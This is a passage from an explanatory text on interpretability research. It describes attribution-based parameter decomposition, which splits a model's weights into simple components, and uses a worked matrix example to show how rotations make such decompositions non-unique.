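*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which splits the weights themselves into components. The components must add up to the original weights, the model should need only a few of them on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible, which roughly means made of low-rank matrices. A component can span several layers, so it can describe a mechanism that no single layer contains.

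In small networks with known mechanisms, the method found the right components. It recovered features from superposition in one test and identified a representation spread over more than one layer in another. These tests don't establish whether the method works on a language model. The original version also takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings.

This comes closer than SAEs to Heimersheim's requirement that features be a property of the weights. Yet it still needs data to determine which components an input uses, and the rotation problem can return. A matrix that reads two perpendicular directions and writes two others has many equally valid decompositions:

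$$W = \mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^\top + \mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}_2^\top = \mathbf{u}_1'\mathbf{v}_1'^\top + \mathbf{u}_2'\mathbf{v}_2'^\top$$

Here the primed pairs come from rotating $(\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2)$ and $(\mathbf{v}_1, \mathbf{v}_2)$ by the same angle. If inputs usually contain only $\mathbf{v}_1$ or only $\mathbf{v}_2$, the first decomposition needs one component per input and the rotated one needs two, so sparsity is a reason to choose the first. If both directions carry a dense Gaussian signal, sparsity doesn't distinguish the two decompositions. Only a nonlinear step elsewhere in the model could then single out one pair of directions. Without such a step, it makes sense to treat the whole matrix and the two-dimensional input subspace it acts on as a single unit.
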